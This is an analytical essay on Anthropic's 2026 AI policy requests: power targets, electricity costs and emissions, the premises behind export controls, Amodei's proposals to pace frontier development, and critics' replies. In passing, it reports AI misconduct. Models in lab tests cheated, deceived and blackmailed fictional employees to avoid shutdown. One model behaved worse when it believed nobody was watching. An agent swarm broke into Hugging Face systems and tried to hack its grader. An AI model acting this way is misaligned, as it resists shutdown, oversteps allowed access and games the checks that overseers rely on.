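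### Whether a company that hedges can set a country a deadline

Amodei would not stake Anthropic on powerful AI arriving in 2027, yet the company had asked the United States for 50 GW of power by that year. He described to Patel the danger that the technology arrives on time but the revenue comes late. That is the top right cell in the table of four cases, where the country's new power goes unused.

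The best reply is that the company would be buying computing and the country would be buying power plants, which cost far less to leave idle. Amodei puts the cost of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt. Suppose that a gas-fired plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt and that the yearly cost of the capital is a tenth of that, or $250 million. Fifty gigawatts of idle plants would then waste $12.5 billion a year, while 50 GW of idle chips would waste $500 billion to $750 billion. Chips are also outdated in a few years, whereas a power plant lasts for decades and can sell to factories and households. Because plants are cheaper and take longer to build, it makes sense to start on them early and buy the chips when demand is clearer.

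The rule for precautions under uncertainty gives the same answer. If a power shortage would leave a gigawatt of chips idle for a year, the loss is about $12.5 billion, while a spare gigawatt of generation costs $250 million. The spare is therefore worth having if the chance of such a shortage is above 2 percent. This overstates the case for the request, because companies that see a shortage coming will delay their chip orders and lose some sales and research time instead. But even a threshold of 20 percent would be modest.

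This reply works well for permits and transmission approvals, which cost little if unused and let companies build when they see demand. It works less well for a national target, which encourages utilities to build whether or not they see demand, and their customers may have to pay for the surplus. Another risk is Collingridge's hedging circle, in which surplus power creates its own demand.

Some of the July proposals would also move the risk of a wrong forecast to taxpayers. Anthropic suggested federal loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who were reluctant to expand because AI's demand for power "might flag". It also wanted the government to guarantee purchases of this equipment if prices fell below a certain level. These manufacturers were hedging for the same reason as Anthropic. The government could reasonably take on some of that risk, since a reserve of transformers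 is useful after storms, but the size of the guarantees should depend on evidence of demand.

Anthropic can therefore ask the country to prepare for 50 GW without contradicting itself. Asking the country to build all of it by a fixed year is harder to defend, because the company reviews its own purchases as its revenue comes in. A target that the government revised every year would have matched Anthropic's practice.

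### Household bills, emissions and local opposition

American electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and several reports name large AI data centres as the main cause, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Data centres raise bills because utilities spread the cost of new lines over all their customers, and because the extra demand raises the market price of power. Customers in seven states of PJM, a regional grid, are paying $4.4 billion for such upgrades. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale prices near data centres as much as 267 percent higher than five years earlier, though the wholesale price is only part of a household's bill.

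In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres require, add new power generation to match their use, and reduce that use when demand peaks. Until the new generation is ready, it promised to estimate how much its data centres have raised electricity prices and cover the increase. Plautz (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that the White House was discussing a similar promise with large technology companies.

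The company can afford this. If a 1 GW data centre raised the price by $1 per megawatt-hour in a region that uses 100 million megawatt-hours a year, other customers would pay an extra $100 million, which is at most 1 percent of what the computing costs. Estimating the increase is harder, because prices also move with the weather and the cost of gas. The pledge also has a large gap, because Anthropic is still "exploring" what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres, and it gets much of its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its newer plan to have partners develop sites for its own use should bring more of its demand under the pledge.

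Emissions depend more directly on the deadline. Anthropic considered new nuclear plants impractical for 2028. It thought solar power, batteries and geothermal energy might be the most economical sources for training sites, but it also wanted faster permits for natural gas. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 50 GW of gas plants running constantly would emit about 175 million tonnes a year, between 3 and 4 percent of current US emissions from energy. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report. A gas plant built in a hurry for 2028 may run for decades, so if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the country will have given up the chance to wait for cleaner sources. Anthropic's February pledge includes water-efficient cooling but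 no limit on carbon.

Anthropic's plan was meant partly to bypass local opposition. The company described state and local zoning as among the most common reasons that energy projects fail, and recommended federal land partly because developers there can avoid it. Zoning is often nearby residents' best chance to object. Anthropic's answer is to choose sites that affect few people, pay developers' share of the costs and work with local leaders. It expects its current projects to bring thousands of construction jobs but only hundreds of permanent ones. A government planning for 2035 could hold ordinary local hearings and still have the power in time, but one that needs a site running by 2028 has a strong reason to avoid them.

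## What the requests assume besides the date

An official who is certain that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 still has to choose between different policies. She could remove every rule that slows American developers down. She could ban chip sales to China and pay for a testing centre, as Anthropic asked. Or she could halt AI research and try to negotiate a treaty.

An early date makes all three policies more urgent, but it isn't a reason to prefer one to another. Each has serious supporters. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. At the other extreme, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible.

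### Four further premises

To get from an early date to Anthropic's requests, one also has to accept most of the following.

| Premise | What rests on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies should lead in AI | Chip controls, laboratory security and part of the case for 50 GW | Washington could share the technology or bargain with its lead |
| A lead can be spent on care | Chip controls as a safety measure | Controls affect who builds powerful AI first, but not how safely |
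| Alignment is hard but manageable | Continuing to build, with tests along the way | If alignment is hopeless, developers should stop; if it is easy, tests need only look for misuse |
| Nobody can enforce a general slowdown | Asking the government to equip itself instead of holding developers back | A slowdown becomes an obvious thing to ask for |

Only the request for better economic data needs none of them.

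Anthropic's main argument for the first premise, made in its May 2026 paper on China, is that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities the lead must be in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, minerals and logistics still matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, it is odd to assume that the United States will still control it. So the first premise depends partly on the third, because a lead is worth much less if the leader can't control what it builds.

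Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, shares the second premise. He also wants the United States to build a lead and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. The difficulty is that the country holds the lead, but individual companies have to use it by taking extra time for safety. If an American company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of its nearest American rival, it can take about one month of extra care before it starts losing customers at home.

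Amodei's fullest defence of the third premise is in his January 2026 essay. He rejected the view that AI will simply do what people train it to do, because models had already cheated, deceived and, in laboratory experiments, blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut them down. He also rejected the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He thought this view assumes a model pursues a single goal with complete consistency, whereas real models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text. He concluded that misalignment was a real risk "with a measurable probability", and that humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

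A comment under the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, objects that the single-mindedness of advanced AI is a conclusion people have argued for carefully and not a hidden assumption. Neither side can yet settle by experiment whether advanced AI would be single-minded, because the systems don't exist. Amodei also reported a finding that makes "manageable" harder to establish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a test model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A government laboratory would also have trouble telling whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well outside them.

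On the fourth premise, Amodei wrote in January that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", because others would go ahead regardless. At most, he proposed using chip controls to hold authoritarian countries back for a few years, so that democracies could use some of that time to build more carefully.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading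 them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he wrote that if they got "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

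His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some such agreements would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
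3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei mentions a worldwide pause but considers it unlikely. He wants a global standards body but admits that giving it "real teeth" would be hard.

Export controls make the second step possible. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore still supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, along with better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. In January he treated the lead mostly as something to gain, but in September he wanted to start using it to slow down.

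*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that trains a significantly better model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would begin with an experimental wait of 14 days.

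### Which premise moved

Amodei's forecast barely changed during the year, but his position on a slowdown reversed. He spoke of powerful AI arriving in a year or two both in January, when he ruled out a slowdown, and in June, three months before he asked for one. In January he had also predicted the acceleration that he later gave as his first reason for slowing down.

His estimate of the danger did rise. In January he had made stronger action conditional on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", but the misbehaviour he described then had occurred in laboratory tests, which critics could dismiss as artificial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company, which by his own standard was a reason to ask for stronger action. He also came to value extra time more, because there was now more to learn from studying the models.

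Neither of his two reasons concerns cooperation, and his view of China has hardly changed. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But in January he also thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, and he now believes companies in democracies could slow down together if outsiders can check them. If powerful AI is one or two years away, an extra year or two would lengthen the wait by at least half. That is a substantial slowdown, so it is hard to argue that he always meant this by spending the buffer.

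### Whether the lead can pay for a slowdown

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. If American developers worked at half speed for two years, they would lose one year of progress, and Chinese developers would catch up after about thirteen months if they kept up their old pace.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories probably would too. The Chinese laboratories stay close behind by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven methods, and getting the rest by hiring or spying. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back from the public for six months, their Chinese competitors would have older models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting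 group where Lifland works, makes the same point in *How to pace the US frontier*.

Delaying releases, however, doesn't slow progress inside American companies, where AI is used to build more AI. Limits on computing power would, and ChinaTalk expects them to shorten the American lead without ending it. Roughly, if having half as many chips causes a delay of about six months, as in the earlier estimate for China, a company that gives up half its chips loses nearly the whole present lead. The US therefore seems able to slow down by a few months without China's agreement and stay ahead, but not by two years unless China slows down almost as much or export controls first make the lead much longer.

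### What rivals and governments did

Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

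Mint's *America versus China* quotes President Trump calling the proposal a "sick conspiracy". He argued that the United States had to keep its advantage over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His argument shares Anthropic's first premise but not the other three. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. That reaction was easy to foresee, since the plan does include cutting off China's chips. It also exposes a tension between the second and third steps, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it as far behind as possible.

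Both governments nevertheless took small steps. Later in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with the large AI companies recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have partly backed away from their promise of employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. By the end of November the second step had produced the outline of a law, but Congress had not acted on it.

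### Too weak for the danger described

Some critics accept that AI is very dangerous and conclude that Anthropic has asked for far too little. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* summed up the January essay as a warning that AI might kill everyone, followed by advice not to take this too seriously or sacrifice too much to prevent it. He found the essay's calls to action weak and its treatment of more worried people unfair. He wanted stronger measures than Amodei did, even though he expected powerful AI later and thought it unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027. These views are compatible because how much to do depends on the danger as well as the timing.

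This criticism applies even more to the March 2025 submission, in which Anthropic asked for almost nothing that would help if the AI itself misbehaved.

The measures of November 2026 are stronger but still fall short of the year or two Amodei wanted in September. Lifland estimated how long they would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, the milestone in his forecasts closest to powerful AI.

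| Waiting period after each new model | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has promised | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 3½ to 5 months |

If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait about seven months after each model to gain a full year. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. An agency could lengthen the wait, and other parts of the law might add to the delay. But nobody has yet proposed numbers that would produce the extra year or two.

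The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie ahead before the danger becomes critical, in which case six waits of 14 days would add twelve weeks.

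Amodei would reply that extreme demands provoke a backlash, and that a slowdown in one country hands the technology to another. The first point is about tactics, and the incidents of 2026 have weakened it, since the heads of several competing companies now say similar things in public. The second point repeats the fourth premise, and his critics have a weaker answer to it. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years and that the American lead is nowhere near long enough, so he wants a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His plan would therefore be close to Amodei's if negotiations failed, and no one knows whether they would.

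The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what Amodei would want if China did agree. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause by every country would remove only the first reason. Thezvi has asked whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant countries, and complains that he never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. A clear answer would show how much his position depends on China and how much on his confidence in alignment.

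### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, criticise policies like Anthropic's from the opposite direction. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before they benefit much from it, and they are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a better model does not quickly give a country much more power, so racing gains little. They also argue that attempts to restrict AI to a few actors are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone else unprepared if the restrictions fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, able to absorb and recover from harm whoever causes it.

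This is a strong argument against rushing AI into every federal office, and it supports Ding's doubts about what chip controls achieve. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects economic effects to lag behind the technology, but by years rather than decades.

The argument is weaker against testing and pacing, because some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in their own developer's evaluation. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if attackers start using a new model at once while most defenders take years to update their systems. That is a reason to build resilience, but also to give defenders more time.

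The two approaches are compatible. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm. They looked for measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a serious danger, and that don't slow the spread of existing AI. Their list includes technologies that help society withstand disruption, ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, and a longer lead over China. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably welcome most of the technologies for withstanding disruption. The longer lead is the hardest to call low-regret, because Ding and Nvidia dispute that controls have few downsides.

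### What Anthropic gains from the date

The third criticism is that forecasting an early date can help Anthropic get electricity, rules that burden small competitors, and a higher share price. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported in January that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition. In September, according to Mint, analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, called the industry's safety appeals "tactical market strategies" and warned that audits and slower development could keep out start-ups that release their models openly. The post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a similar charge about the arms race with China, which its author expects to be very profitable for Anthropic.

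*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A rule that holds every company back equally tends to leave the leader in front. Karpf's shorter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

Some of Amodei's requests would cost his company money. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the law, and states to be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. A company interested only in protecting itself would ask for the opposite of both. These requests are hard to explain as lobbying for profit, though they don't prove that he is disinterested.

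Motive also matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can examine the argument that a lead has to be large enough to allow a slowdown, and Anthropic's gain from the argument doesn't weaken it. METR has investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed a company other than Anthropic. Nvidia has at least as much money at stake in chip exports as Anthropic has in stopping them, so discounting interested parties doesn't favour either side of that debate. Anthropic's interests are a good reason for caution when the public has to take its word, as with the abilities of its unreleased models, and the forecast date rests partly on such evidence.

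The premise that alignment is hard but manageable deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic's reputation for safety would be worth little if alignment were easy, and the company would have promised to stop if it were hopeless. The belief in between lets the company keep selling AI while warning about it. That belief may well be true, and many researchers with no shares in Anthropic hold it, but the company is badly placed to judge it.

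Karpf's main proposal doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing. By November Amodei was also asking for a law that would make their access compulsory and let the government block a dangerous model. Such a law would bind Anthropic whatever its motives.
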